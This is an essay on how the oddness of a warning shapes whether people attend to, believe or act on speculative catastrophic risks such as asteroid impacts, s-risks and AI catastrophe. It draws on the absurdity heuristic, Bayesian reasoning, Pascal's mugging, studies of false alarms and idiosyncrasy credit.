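# How Strangeness Affects Whether People Take Speculative Catastrophic Risks Seriously

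## Which risks sound strange, and what it means to take them seriously

A speculative catastrophic risk is a possible disaster so large and so far outside ordinary experience that the case for worrying about it rests mainly on argument, calculation and indirect evidence. Scientists and philosophers have warned of such risks, including asteroid impacts, hostile machines and computer programs that might suffer. Many of these warnings sound bizarre, and the people who issue them often suspect, perhaps wrongly, that others ignore the warnings more because of how they sound than because of any flaw in the evidence.

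An early statement of this problem came from a meeting on the danger from asteroids and comets that cross the Earth's path. Delegates from member governments of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich states, met scientists at a European Space Agency centre in Frascati, Italy, from 20 to 22 January 2003. Stefan Michalowski of the OECD told a reporter that "the biggest barrier we have is overcoming what we call the 'giggle factor'", and added that the threat did not seem real to many people (Lyman 2003, *'Giggle factor' is no laughing matter to scientists*). Marcello Coradini, who ran the space agency's solar system exploration unit, answered that the odds of an asteroid hitting the Earth one day were "1-in-1".

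The meeting's final report, the OECD's *NEO Report from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (2003), confirms that most OECD governments had not considered the threat and had done nothing about it. But the report also contains more ordinary reasons for doing nothing. The frequency and effects of impacts were uncertain, nobody could reliably say what detection and defence would cost, and deflecting an asteroid on a collision course might be a project on the scale of the Apollo programme. A finance ministry could balk at that without finding the threat laughable. Michalowski's remark deserves some weight because he had tried to get a hearing, but he had not measured anything.

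### Existential risk, s-risk and digital sentience

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. A clear example is a collision with an asteroid large enough to kill everyone. The definition also covers disasters that leave people alive, such as a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Extinction alone would not be an adequate definition, because the catastrophe would be dying out early. As the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will eventually run down.

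The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, defined *s-risks* (the s stands for suffering) as events that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. The current text, from August 2019, refers instead to "cosmically significant amounts" of suffering, meaning significant relative to the suffering one should expect in the future anyway. One of several possibilities discussed in DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* is that settlers carry wildlife to planets throughout the galaxy without considering what the animals go through.

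An s-risk need not be an existential risk. Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals, to which some event adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones. There would be only one unhappy individual for every ten billion happy ones, so the event would barely affect humanity's prospects. Yet the unhappy individuals would outnumber all the people who have ever lived by roughly a hundred trillion to one. Conversely, an empty universe would be an existential catastrophe but would contain no suffering.

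*Digital sentience* is the capacity of a computer system to have experiences, including pleasant and unpleasant ones. For example, a detailed simulation of a human brain would be sentient if it felt pain when its simulated hand touched a simulated stove, but not if it only computed the hand's withdrawal. DiGiovanni notes that some theories of consciousness allow digital minds to suffer and that philosophers dispute this. Warnings about s-risks combine digital sentience, which is not itself a disaster, with the claims that such minds could be extremely numerous and that the people running them might not notice or care how they felt. A listener who is certain that no computer can feel may dismiss all s-risks that depend on digital sentience, but this would not rule out those involving wild animals.

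### Strangeness and four things it is not

*Strangeness* is how far a claim departs from what a listener regards as normal to believe or discuss. It depends on the listener as much as on the claim, so astronomers may routinely discuss an idea that cabinet ministers would laugh at. A remedy can also seem strange when the danger is ordinary. Lara Mani, a global risk researcher, wants scientists to study ways of manipulating the magma under active volcanoes. The University of Cambridge quoted her in 2022 acknowledging that this "may seem inconceivable", but adding that deflecting asteroids had seemed so too until NASA set up a planetary defence office in 2016.

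Catastrophes that sound strange are often also improbable, unprecedented, far in the future or horrible to think about. Any of these qualities might put a listener off even if the catastrophe didn't sound strange.

A risk can be improbable without seeming strange. The US Geological Survey (USGS), in *Questions about supervolcanoes*, puts the yearly chance of another Yellowstone eruption big enough to form a caldera (a vast crater of collapse) at about 1 in 730,000, or roughly 1 in 7,300 per century. It describes this as similar to the chance of a hit by an asteroid 1 kilometre wide. The USGS warns that the estimate is uncertain because it averages only two intervals between three past eruptions. Jacob Lowenstern, a geologist at the agency, gave Time a figure of 1 in 10,000 per century. A giant eruption is thus about as improbable as a giant impact, but it doesn't seem strange, because everybody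 knows that volcanoes erupt. A minister who asked about Yellowstone probably wouldn't be laughed at. Coradini's remark shows that a risk can also seem strange without being improbable, since people giggled about impacts even though one is certain over a long enough period.

Strange risks can also have precedents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told the journal Global Policy that existential risk "has never happened in all of human history", and human extinction could not have, since nobody would be left to record it. But asteroids have hit the Earth many times. One probably killed off the dinosaurs, and the object that devastated the Tunguska region of Siberia in 1908 could, according to the OECD, have caused millions of casualties over a large city. The delegates at Frascati visited a crater about 100 kilometres away that, according to a preliminary analysis, an iron asteroid had made about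 1,500 years earlier. People had laughed at the asteroid risk despite these precedents. Yet they don't find it odd when a general or a novelist discusses a full-scale nuclear war between great powers, which has never happened. DiGiovanni concedes that nothing on the scale of s-risks has ever occurred, but offers factory farming, which by 2020 was killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat, as a partial precedent.

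Remoteness in time is just as easy to separate from strangeness. The heat death of the universe, which Greaves uses in her argument, is about as remote as an event can be, yet it is textbook physics. The claim that a program running today is in pain concerns the present, but many listeners will find it far stranger.

Unpleasantness is harder to separate from strangeness, because catastrophes are unpleasant by definition. Althaus and Gloor argue that people recoil from horrific possibilities, and that regularly thinking about vast suffering is demotivating and may lead to depression, whereas working for a utopia is inspiring. They add that s-risks are also neglected because they lie in the distant future and often involve "unusual or small minds" that arouse little empathy. Only the last of these reasons is close to strangeness. Althaus and Gloor did not test their psychological argument on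 anyone, but it suggests a comparison. They allow that an advanced AI might accidentally create happy digital minds as well as suffering ones. The happy version is just as strange but much nicer to contemplate, so if people dismissed both equally, horror could not be the reason.

### Attention, belief, priority, action

*Receptivity* is willingness to attend to a claim, believe it, rank it as a priority or act on it. A warning can fail at any of these levels. In 2003, most OECD governments had failed at attention, since they had not considered asteroids at all. In some of these countries, scientists had been studying asteroids for years, but no official was responsible for considering the risk to the public, and the research had not led to any government action.

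Belief usually means a stated probability, or agreement with a sentence in a questionnaire. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is a typical study. It compares 89 people's estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI before and after an event at Harvard University. The average rose by 6 percentage points; 29 people raised their estimates, 6 lowered theirs and 54 gave the same answer. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, the average rose by 12 points.

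These people had come to the event, so they were already paying attention to the subject. But someone whose estimate goes from 10 to 16 per cent may still rank the danger below rent, hospitals and schools, and someone who ranks it high may never vote, give money or change jobs because of it. Polls of the general public have a further weakness, because the pollster supplies the attention. A respondent who has never thought about machine takeover must think about it for ten seconds in order to answer, and the answer commits them to nothing. If strangeness does harm, polls may miss it. It may keep the subject out of conversation before anyone is asked about it, or it may later stop an official who privately accepts the evidence from putting his name to a budget line that colleagues will laugh at.

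People sometimes take precautions against events they do not expect to happen. They insure their houses without believing that they will burn down, and Michalowski compared the OECD's recommendations to an insurance policy, something "you hope you never need". A poll of how many people believe a catastrophe will happen therefore does not show whether the public would pay for precautions.

People can fail to take a risk seriously even when it sounds perfectly normal, as volcanoes show. Mani and her co-author Mike Cassidy, a volcano expert, put the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption in the next hundred years at one in six. The last one, in Indonesia in 1815, killed an estimated 100,000 people locally and cooled the world by about a degree, which caused crop failure and famine. Mani estimates that such a catastrophe is hundreds of times more likely than an asteroid or comet collision with similar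 effects on the climate. Yet she says that hundreds of millions of dollars a year go to the asteroid threat, while preparation for volcanoes is underfunded. Only 27 per cent of eruptions since 1950 have had a seismometer near them. Mani and Cassidy attribute part of this neglect to a "broad misconception" that the risk is low.

### Would a less odd claim have fared better?

Strangeness caused people to dismiss a claim if they would have taken it more seriously had it sounded less odd, with the same evidence behind it. The evidence has to stay the same in this comparison because weak evidence could also explain the dismissal. The expected date of the danger, how horrifying it is, and the interests of whoever would have to pay also have to stay the same.

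Large volcanic eruptions and large asteroid impacts come close to being such a pair. Asteroid risk, which people used to laugh at, now gets more money than volcanic risk, which they never did. This is evidence against the giggle factor but doesn't refute it, because the comparison dates from 2022, when asteroids no longer seemed nearly so odd. Governments can also spend money on stopping an asteroid. The OECD observed that asteroid impacts differ from more familiar natural hazards in that engineers could potentially prevent the disaster altogether. Strangeness may have delayed the asteroid programmes by years and still have mattered less, in the end, than the existence of a remedy.

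For *A randomized controlled study of reviewer bias against an unconventional therapy*, Resch, Ernst and Garrow (2000) wrote a short report of an invented trial of an obesity treatment and sent it for peer review to 398 experts, each randomly assigned one of two versions. According to the journalist Geoff Watts, the treatment was hydroxycitrate, an orthodox drug, in one version and homeopathic sulphur in the other. Everything else was identical. Reviewers gave the homeopathic report a significantly lower overall rating for importance, on a scale that began at "trivial even if true". The two versions scored about the same on eight more specific criteria, including methodology and reliability. Garrow was surprised that the gap in the overall rating was so small, and thought that a sound trial of an unconventional treatment would still have a good chance of publication.

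Even this design does not fully separate strangeness from low plausibility. In *Biased Reviewers?*, a letter about the study, Green asked whether the unconventional treatment was scientifically valid and whether there had been any rationale for using it. This is a serious objection, because a reviewer with good grounds to think homeopathy cannot work may reasonably take a positive result for a fluke, and then she is responding to low plausibility. Two reports can contain the same evidence for claims that were very different in plausibility beforehand. Still, a reviewer who suspected a fluke ought to have marked the paper down for reliability, and on the whole the reviewers did not. And a homeopathic remedy that worked would be a far bigger discovery than one more diet drug, so a low mark for importance "even if true" looks more like distaste than calculation.

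Theory can help most with separating strangeness from implausibility. A theory of how people judge odd claims can specify when a listener is right to dismiss one without hearing it out and when doing so throws away information, but it can't show how often either happens. Experiments can measure that, and random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference to the one thing they changed. However, the subjects usually read a page and fill in a form, with nothing at stake. Surveys reach many more people and can follow opinion for years or compare groups, as *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) does with AI researchers and the public. But they rarely record why people think what they do, and respondents may not know the reason themselves.

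Studying how real institutions act over decades requires case histories. In these, the evidence, the advocates, the available remedies and the strangeness of the claim tend to change together, so the effect of strangeness is hard to isolate. Historians can also study only the warnings that somebody recorded and kept, so their sample will miss any that people dropped early because of ridicule.

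## How a listener judges a claim that sounds absurd

Nobody examines every warning they hear. Someone who reads that demonologists are about to destroy the world will not ask for evidence, and few people would blame her. But she may also dismiss a warning about asteroids or intelligent machines without asking for evidence, and the two decisions will probably feel the same to her.

### What sets off the dismissal

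The *absurdity heuristic* is the rule of thumb of rejecting a claim without examining it because it sounds ridiculous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, described it in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007) as the mirror image of the representativeness heuristic, which is the habit of judging how likely something is to have come from a source by how closely it resembles what that source usually produces. An egg that unscrambles itself resembles nothing that eggs normally do, so people judge it impossible without considering the physics. Yudkowsky also suspected that people object more strongly when a strange claim would ruin a plan or suggests a swindle. A man who says he saw a little blue man in the street seems merely eccentric, but people get angry if he asks for their wallet in return for gold that the little blue man will bring.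 Warnings of strange catastrophes usually come with a request for money or a change of policy, so they may provoke the angrier reaction. However, Yudkowsky ran no experiment on this, and the anger in his example could come from the request for money rather than the strangeness of the claim.

A post on Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, describes a "silliness heuristic". It responds to press coverage of a Cambridge project on existential risk, which newspapers illustrated with red-eyed robot heads and nicknamed the "Terminator centre". The post distinguishes four kinds of silliness. A claim is epistemically silly if it seems obviously false, offends common sense or lacks credible experts. It is practically silly if its truth would make no difference to the listener. It is socially silly if considering it would make the listener look foolish or associate her with people of low status,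 and politically silly if discussing it would harm her community, attract few supporters or offend against something sacred.

Only epistemic silliness has much to do with whether a claim is true, and a listener in a hurry doesn't assess even that properly. She judges the claim by what it resembles, then stops examining it. If she mentions the lack of experts at all, she does so afterwards, to end the discussion. She hasn't checked what experts think because the claim seems too silly to be worth the effort, so she never learns that they disagree, which should have made her hesitate. A claim can also seem silly by association. For example, a newspaper may print a picture of a killer robot next to a researcher's words even after he has explained at length that the danger he studies is nothing like one.

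Social and political silliness are the kinds closest to strangeness. Practical silliness differs from strangeness, since the heat death of the universe affects nobody's plans but doesn't sound strange.

Yudkowsky thought the absurdity heuristic had some use, since nearly everything people drop does fall. He argued that it becomes a bias when a listener ignores better information. A rising helium balloon looks absurd to someone who knows only that things fall, but anyone who can calculate its lift should trust the calculation. In 1913 prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud, partly for claiming that radio would carry a human voice across the Atlantic before many years. Yudkowsky argued that statistics should also override common sense when the two conflict, and gave the example of the contentious finding that extra spending on medicine has no net effect. He thought the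 heuristic doesn't work over periods of fifty years or so, because the surface details of life change too much.

The absurd-sounding developments of the 20th century do not mean that anything can happen. As Yudkowsky pointed out, none of them broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists knew by 1850. One of his readers replied that nuclear reactions do break the law as physicists understood it in 1850, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy.

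### Bayes' rule and the starting probability

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a listener should assign to a danger after someone has warned her of it. She needs three numbers. One is her *prior*, the probability she gave the danger before the warning. The others describe the source, namely how likely it is to issue a warning if the danger is real and how likely it is to do so if there is no danger. The rule is:

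P(danger | warning) = P(danger) × P(warning | danger) ÷ [P(danger) × P(warning | danger) + P(no danger) × P(warning | no danger)]

Suppose a listener initially thinks that 1 in 1,000 possible dangers of a certain sort is real, and that a scientific panel warns of 90 per cent of the real ones and 1 per cent of the others. Out of 100,000 such dangers, 100 are real, and the panel warns of 90 of them. It also warns of 999 of the 99,900 that are not real. So although the panel seldom makes a mistake, only 90 of its 1,089 warnings, or about 8 per cent, are true.

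Now suppose another listener hears the same panel but starts with a prior of 0.2. Of 100,000 possible dangers, 20,000 are real, and the panel warns of 18,000 of them. It also raises 800 false alarms, so she should be about 96 per cent sure that the danger is real. The two listeners trust the panel equally and neither has made an error, but one ends up thinking the danger is unlikely and the other thinks it is almost certain.

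Even the sceptic should not ignore the warning, though. It raises her probability more than eightyfold, to about 8 per cent, and nobody would board an aeroplane with that chance of crashing. To justify ignoring it, she would need a much lower prior. If her prior were one in a million, the panel's warning would raise her probability to about 1 in 11,000, not far below the US Geological Survey's figure for a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next century.

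The reasoning so far treats the panel's reliability as fixed. A real listener might also trust the panel less because its warning is so odd, and then the warning would persuade her less.

Much of the disagreement over strange risks is about how to set the prior, the probability a listener starts from. For asteroids, she can estimate it from the craters left by past impacts. For a danger with no precedent, she might count how often people have predicted the end of the world, look for doubtful steps in the proposed mechanism, or rely on her first impression of the claim. Practical Ethics compares three cases. If experts gave very different estimates of the chance that a nearby asteroid would hit the Earth, most people would pay astronomers to find out who was right. Hardly anyone would pay for a study of the risk from summoning demons. Many people treat the risk from machine intelligence like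 the risk from demons, although experts disagree about it as they do about the imagined asteroid.

A listener can reasonably give an odd claim a lower prior, since odd claims are surely false more often than normal ones. But she makes a mistake if she counts the oddness more than once. She might mark a claim down because it sounds bizarre, and again because respectable people never discuss it, even though they avoid it because it sounds bizarre to them too.

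### The case for not listening

The best defence of dismissal is that attention is limited. David Krueger, in *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* (2019), tried to explain why machine learning researchers did not worry about AI killing everyone ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He thought that many of them had never given the argument the time of day, and that they might be right not to. Anyone who examines an argument in order to find out whether it deserves examination has already spent the time. So people have to decide from the outside, by rules of thumb, and he listed eight by which a researcher might reject the idea of an AI takeover:

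- only outsiders believe it
- opponents of new technology have a poor record
- nobody can say concretely how it would happen
- it comes from science fiction
- nobody can test it
- it is too extreme
- it doesn't fit the researcher's own experience of AI systems
- it is too far off

Most of these complaints are not about strangeness. They would also count against a dull forecast for 2090 if nobody could test it or explain how it would come true. The complaint about science fiction is about strangeness, and the ones about extremity and personal experience partly are. Krueger's imaginary researcher finds his own systems "dumb as doorknobs", which is evidence about the systems of 2019 and can go out of date. So we can't assume that a researcher who dismisses the case for AI catastrophe does so because it sounds weird.

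Some readers disliked Krueger's list. One, who claimed to be among the more senior people in AI safety, complained that several entries were deliberate strawmen. Krueger said he did not believe that only outsiders were worried, and was writing from the point of view of someone who had barely encountered the arguments. Another reader had stayed out of the field for years because good research is hard without frequent signs of whether it is working. But that reader also argued that trusting only what someone has already tested would rule out every warning that people must act on before the event. This seems right, so the complaint about testing is a better reason for a scientist to choose another subject than to dismiss the danger.

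Krueger also limited the defence. He thought that researchers should not refuse to consider a well-made case from a person they respect, although he was unsure whether they had any obligation to consider a few headlines about Elon Musk. Someone who has read the arguments should judge them directly, because she has already done the work that the rules of thumb were supposed to save her.

The entry on science fiction rests on the fact that novelists and screenwriters choose their premises to entertain. This changes what a listener can infer from having heard of a premise, though it doesn't make the premise false. Suppose, for illustration, that one idea in ten is well supported, one in ten would make a good film, and the two qualities are unrelated. People hear of an idea only if it has at least one of these qualities, so out of 1,000 ideas they hear of 190. Of those, 100 are well supported,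 which makes fame a fairly good sign. But of the 100 ideas that would make good films, only 10 are well supported. A listener who learns that a famous idea would make a good film should therefore lower her confidence in it from 53 per cent to 10 per cent.

This is a real effect, but 10 per cent is also the share of well-supported ideas among all 1,000. The argument is therefore a reason to stop counting an idea's fame in its favour, but not a reason to count it against the idea. If dramatic ideas were false more often than others, appearing in a film would count against an idea, but somebody would have to show that they are. Asteroid impacts, for example, are real events that have also provided the plot of at least one film.

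In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, the blogger Scott Alexander defends judging claims by their absurdity. He had made fun of Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, and a reader asked whether he was falling for the absurdity heuristic. Alexander replied that every argument ends in some judgement of absurdity. If he calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget, he would be assuming that the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. He could check the costs of other Saudi projects, but then he would be assuming that Saudi Arabia is not hiding some amazing construction technology, and his only reason to rule that out is that it would be absurd. People have to question some of their assumptions to avoid being closed-minded, but they would never finish if they questioned all of them.

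So a listener can be criticized for relying on her sense of the absurd too early, but not for relying on it at some point. In public debate Alexander would stop at the first assumption that the other side accepts, so he thinks mockery was enough for Neom, a project that hardly any of his readers would defend. It is not enough for AI catastrophe, because informed people take both sides. For private thinking he offers only what he calls parts of a mediocre answer. One is to keep a record of predictions. If things you give a 1 per cent chance happen a third of the time, you are calling things absurd too soon. Another is to occasionally investigate something you feel certain about. He also suggests asking why the claim came to your attention. A random number between one and a million that nobody has mentioned needs no investigation, but if a government proposes to spend $500 billion on a building,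 somebody should explain why. Alexander's explanation is that the king is a megalomaniac and his subjects are afraid to object. He admits that he hates arguments of this type and that they always fail.

### Pascal's mugging

The thought experiment known as *Pascal's mugging* gives another reason to want a rule that lets people walk away. A stranger demands five pounds and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers to torture 10³⁰ people. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in 10²⁰. Multiplying the two gives an expected ten billion victims if you refuse, so you ought to pay. If you doubt him more, he can claim a bigger number. The thought experiment is named after Pascal's argument that a small chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to believe in God. Krueger mentions it as one of the dangers of listening to every argument.

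One response is that the probability falls as the stranger raises the number. A claim to hold power over 10⁴⁰ people may deserve far less belief than a claim to hold power over 10³⁰, but philosophers have not agreed on how fast the probability should fall. Another response is to ignore any probability below some threshold, though the comments under the Practical Ethics post show how hard it is to choose one. A yearly risk of 1 in 7 billion of killing everyone seems a reasonable threshold if only people alive today count, because any smaller risk would amount to less than one expected death per year in a world of 7 billion people. The threshold has to be lower, perhaps absurdly low, if all future generations count as well. Nor can anyone estimate such probabilities with much confidence. If each argument that something is safe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, it takes three or four independent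 arguments to establish that the risk is as small as 1 in 7 billion.

The post's own advice has the same problem. It recommends checking a claim with effort proportional to the claim's probability, its importance if true, and the future effort that checking would save. A mugger can make the importance as large as he likes. The advice is sensible for a first look, which takes an afternoon, but without some limit it would commit people to spending their lives checking the claims of whoever made the biggest threat.

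Pascal's mugging is a worry about tiny probabilities and huge stakes rather than strangeness. It gives no reason to ignore a danger with an 8 per cent chance of being real, however odd it sounds. It is a stronger objection to the argument that, because 10²⁵ beings might suffer, a risk deserves priority even if its probability is negligible. A listener can reject that argument without thinking the scenario ridiculous.

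### How often "absurd" turns out to be wrong

Yudkowsky claimed that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic has done worse than maximum entropy, and that people "would have been better off saying 'I don't know'". Maximum entropy here means giving every possible answer equal probability, such as one half each for yes and no.

Whether a claim's absurdity counts against it depends on what "absurd" means. One of Yudkowsky's readers noted that it can mean either that the claim lacks surface plausibility or that its probability is below one in a hundred or one in a thousand. The reader suspected that a lack of surface plausibility is weak evidence against a claim, but agreed that it could never justify a probability that low for a prediction about the distant future.

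The second meaning can be tested on paper. Forecasters are commonly scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A listener who gives every absurd-sounding prediction a 1 per cent chance scores worse than someone who always says 50 per cent only if more than about 15 per cent of the predictions come true. If she gives them 0.1 per cent, the threshold is about 10 per cent, and if she gives them one in a million, it is about 5 per cent. If she takes "absurd" to mean impossible and gives them no chance at all, a single one coming true makes her score permanently and infinitely bad. If she says 1 per cent and one in ten of the predictions comes true, she would have done much better to say 10 per cent, but she still beats the person who always says 50 per cent.

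It seems very unlikely that 15 per cent of the past's absurd predictions came true. A commenter on the essay objected that the absurdities people remember are a "highly self-selected sample". People retell the story of De Forest's radio because the voice did cross the Atlantic, but they don't tell stories about the fraudulent inventors of 1913 whose machines did not work. Another reader quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan, who said that people had laughed at great men but "also laughed at Bozo the Clown".

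Yudkowsky may still be right about the future as a whole. Imagine 1,000 absurd predictions, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of coming true. A listener who rejects every one will be right roughly 990 times. But the chance that none of them comes true is about 1 in 23,000, so if she concludes that nothing absurd will happen, she is almost certainly wrong. If the predictions are warnings of catastrophe, the ten or so she wrongly rejected could easily do enough harm to outweigh the effort of investigating all 1,000.

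Warnings that proved right need to be compared with prophecies of doom that failed. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, a Guardian review of a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, Shariatmadari (2025) notes that the book gives examples of dangers that people ignored, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl. He answers with Malthus's population apocalypse and the Y2K computer bug. He adds that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010 at the latest, but allows that a serial doom-monger can be right in the end. Y2K is a weak counterexample, because programmers spent years repairing the bug before the date arrived, and a disaster that people prevent looks afterwards like one that was never coming. Also, neither overpopulation nor a fault in a database's date field is a bizarre thing to fear.

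Richard Clarke, an American security expert, and his research partner R.P. Eddy studied people who gave accurate warnings that nobody heeded, whom they call Cassandras. Clarke told Big Think that Cassandras tend to be recognised experts who work from data and have never predicted a disaster before. But the pair picked their historical cases because the warnings had come true. To test whether this profile helps identify accurate warnings, one would also need to know how many people who fit it gave warnings that were wrong.

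Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a book in which Allan Mazur of Syracuse University examined 31 public controversies over the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971, taken from a list that an earlier researcher had compiled by 1977. He found that 18 of the warnings had held up and 13 had not. Warnings that began as a report of ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more often than those from government agents or citizens' groups. Warnings that came singly were also true more often than those that came amid other scares. Hype did not make a warning more or less likely to be true. Mazur's clues can mislead. They would have counted against Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring*, because she was a writer without a research post and her readers had just lived through other scares, one of them false.

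Mazur's work gives some support to Clarke's preference for experts, which is encouraging because a listener can quickly check who is speaking. But it provides little evidence about bizarre warnings. The hazards it covers, such as pesticides and drugs, are ordinary, and the original list included only warnings that had already become public issues, which left out the ones people laughed off.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They judged only four to be false alarms: swine flu in the United States in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. They judged about a third of the 88 to be real risks and found that scientists had not settled the question in another third. They concluded that governments have little reason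 to fear false alarms.

Hansen and Tickner's figure of four false alarms out of 88 doesn't measure how often warnings turn out false, because they counted a false alarm only if a government had acted on it and scientists had later become highly confident that there was no danger. Their count leaves out the supposed links between coffee and pancreatic cancer and between the MMR vaccine and autism, since no regulator acted on them, but these are the cases that matter to someone deciding whether to believe the next warning. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the study used questionable criteria and called highly uncertain risks "real". The four false alarms also did harm. The measures against swine flu led to some deaths and drew resources away from other health risks.

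To test Yudkowsky's claim, someone would have to choose a list of predictions before looking at the results, have people rate how absurd each one had sounded at the time, and count how many came true. The blogger Dan Luu took the first step by drawing his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, but he wanted to compare methods of prediction, not degrees of oddity. Memory might distort such a count in both directions, because people forget predictions that failed and also forget that they laughed at some that came true. A commenter at Practical Ethics remarked that when a silly risk comes about, people call it a "black swan" and may admit that they dismissed it, but never that they found it funny.

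### Other reasons why people ignore unlikely disasters

A listener can neglect a catastrophe for reasons other than how odd it sounds. One is *availability*, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Clarke told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about "first occurrence syndrome", in which, as MIT News reported, decision makers ignore a possible disaster because it has never happened before. This effect can be hard to tell from the effect of strangeness, as with asteroids. Clarke says that people giggle when he asks them about a giant asteroid destroying a city, both because they have seen science fiction films about it and because they have never seen it happen.

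People may neglect a catastrophic risk because they can't recall an example of it (availability) or because it sounds silly (strangeness). A disaster film should raise concern in the first case and lower it in the second, so one could test the two explanations by measuring concern about asteroids before and after people watch *Armageddon*. Only availability would lead people to neglect unfamiliar disasters that sound sensible. The neglect of volcanoes fits availability better, since nobody alive remembers the last magnitude 7 eruption. If availability is the cause, concern should also jump after any vivid disaster and fade as people forget it, even if the idea remains respectable.

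People also tend to give rare events too little weight when they learn the odds from experience, partly because many of them never see the event happen. If a flood has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, about four in five people who live beside the river for twenty years will never see one, so they learn from experience to think the river is safe. The tendency often disappears, or even reverses, when people read the odds as a number. This clearly distinguishes it from the effect of strangeness, because a strange claim should sound just as strange with a number attached. The tendency should also affect people who deal with risk for a living, even when the risks don't seem absurd to them. A commenter at Practical Ethics who had worked on risk analysis for large infrastructure projects recalled that the team quickly ignored anything outside normal experience, though the collapse of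 a bridge can be catastrophic.

Insensitivity to scale is a failure to care much more about a harm when it is much larger. Someone might offer about the same sum to prevent 2,000 deaths as to prevent 200,000. This would affect strange and ordinary catastrophes equally. A listener who is insensitive to scale may believe a warning about human extinction and still rank it no higher than a warning about a bad epidemic. The absurdity heuristic should lead her to dismiss the warning earlier, before she considers the number of victims. An experimenter could separate the two effects by telling people the same story with a thousand deaths, a billion deaths or the end of humanity, and experiments on extinction messages have tried versions of this. If strangeness is what puts people off, they should reject a story about an invasion by self-copying machines even when it kills only a thousand people.

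## What a strange claim does to the speaker's credibility

Real listeners judge the speaker along with the claim, unlike the listener in the earlier example, who trusted the scientific panel just as much after its odd warning as before. If a man announces at lunch that computers are suffering, his colleagues may listen less closely when he talks about the budget. They might have taken his claim as evidence of poor judgement, or they might dislike people who break the group's unwritten rules about what to discuss, whether or not what they say is true.

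### Idiosyncrasy credit

Leaders seem to uphold their groups' norms, yet they are also the people who change them. Hollander (1958) tried to resolve this paradox in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* with the concept of *idiosyncrasy credit*, the standing a person builds up in a group that lets them deviate from its norms without losing influence. He described it as a balance of the other members' good impressions of that person.

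Members earn credit by being good at whatever the group exists to do, or through unrelated qualities such as being pleasant company or having high status elsewhere. Each deviation reduces that credit by an amount that depends on how serious it is and how often the person deviates. When the credit runs out, the others push the person out or stop thinking of him as a member. In Hollander's examples from 1950s America, someone who publicly supported communism would quickly use up his credit with society at large, and a student might do the same with his fraternity by growing a beard.

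A beard isn't evidence of anything, so the fraternity's reaction can't be an inference about the student's judgement. A speaker could lose credit for a warning in the same way, even among people who privately suspect he is right.

A speaker's credit holds only within a particular group, so an astronomer may have plenty among astronomers and none in a cabinet meeting. Hollander thought that a high-status member loses less credit than a marginal one for the same deviation. A newcomer therefore does better to conform first and deviate later, once the others have seen that he is competent.

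High standing does not always protect people, though. According to Hollander, leaders can break the rules that apply to ordinary members but not the rules that come with their own role. If the group expects its leader to innovate, he can lose status by playing safe. Wahrman's doctoral thesis in sociology, *Status, Expectations and Sanctions for Deviance*, set out to explain why high-status members who deviate sometimes go largely unpunished and sometimes are punished more harshly than anyone else. A government's chief scientist could probably dress eccentrically without much penalty. But people expect sober judgement about evidence from someone in that job, so a bizarre warning might damage her credibility more than it would a junior official's.

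Phillips (2001), in the American Journal of Sociology, cites a series of studies in which people of middle status conformed the most. They value their membership in the group but feel insecure in it, while people at the top are confident of being accepted and people at the bottom feel free to defy convention. If warnings follow the same pattern, the first people to issue a strange one will tend to be either eminent or obscure, and mid-career researchers, who may be the best placed to check the details, will keep quiet.

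Hollander's 1958 paper was purely theoretical, but in 1960 he published an experiment. He placed an accomplice in small groups of students who had to agree on answers to a series of problems. The accomplice was usually right, and his influence grew as the trials went on. He had more influence if he followed the group's procedures at first than if he broke them from the start. But sociologists who repeated the experiment in 1972 found roughly the opposite. A competent accomplice who broke the rules early had more influence, although the others liked him less. So there is better evidence that people listen to a competent speaker than that the speaker must conform first.

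### Weirdness points

Members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with time and money, call idiosyncrasy credit "weirdness points". An essay that circulated among them in 2014 turned the idea into practical advice, though its writer apparently didn't know of Hollander's work until a reader mentioned it. The reasoning was that people have a limited supply of these points, and that one odd trait makes the rest of a person look odd too. Someone who urges his friends to give away half their income, become vegan, sign up to have their bodies frozen after death and demand open borders will meet a lot of resistance, and might do better to choose one of the four.

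The essay advised readers to choose their cause by how much good the advocacy would do, and to dress conventionally so as not to waste points on their clothes. It recommended campaigning for ordinary policies that are almost as good as the strange ones. For example, an American who wants a universal basic income could press for better tax credits for low earners. It also recommended the sales techniques of starting with a small request and building up, or starting with an enormous one and retreating to a smaller one. Finally, it suggested that the movement separate its causes, perhaps by leaving AI risk to one specialist institute and saying little about it when giving careers advice.

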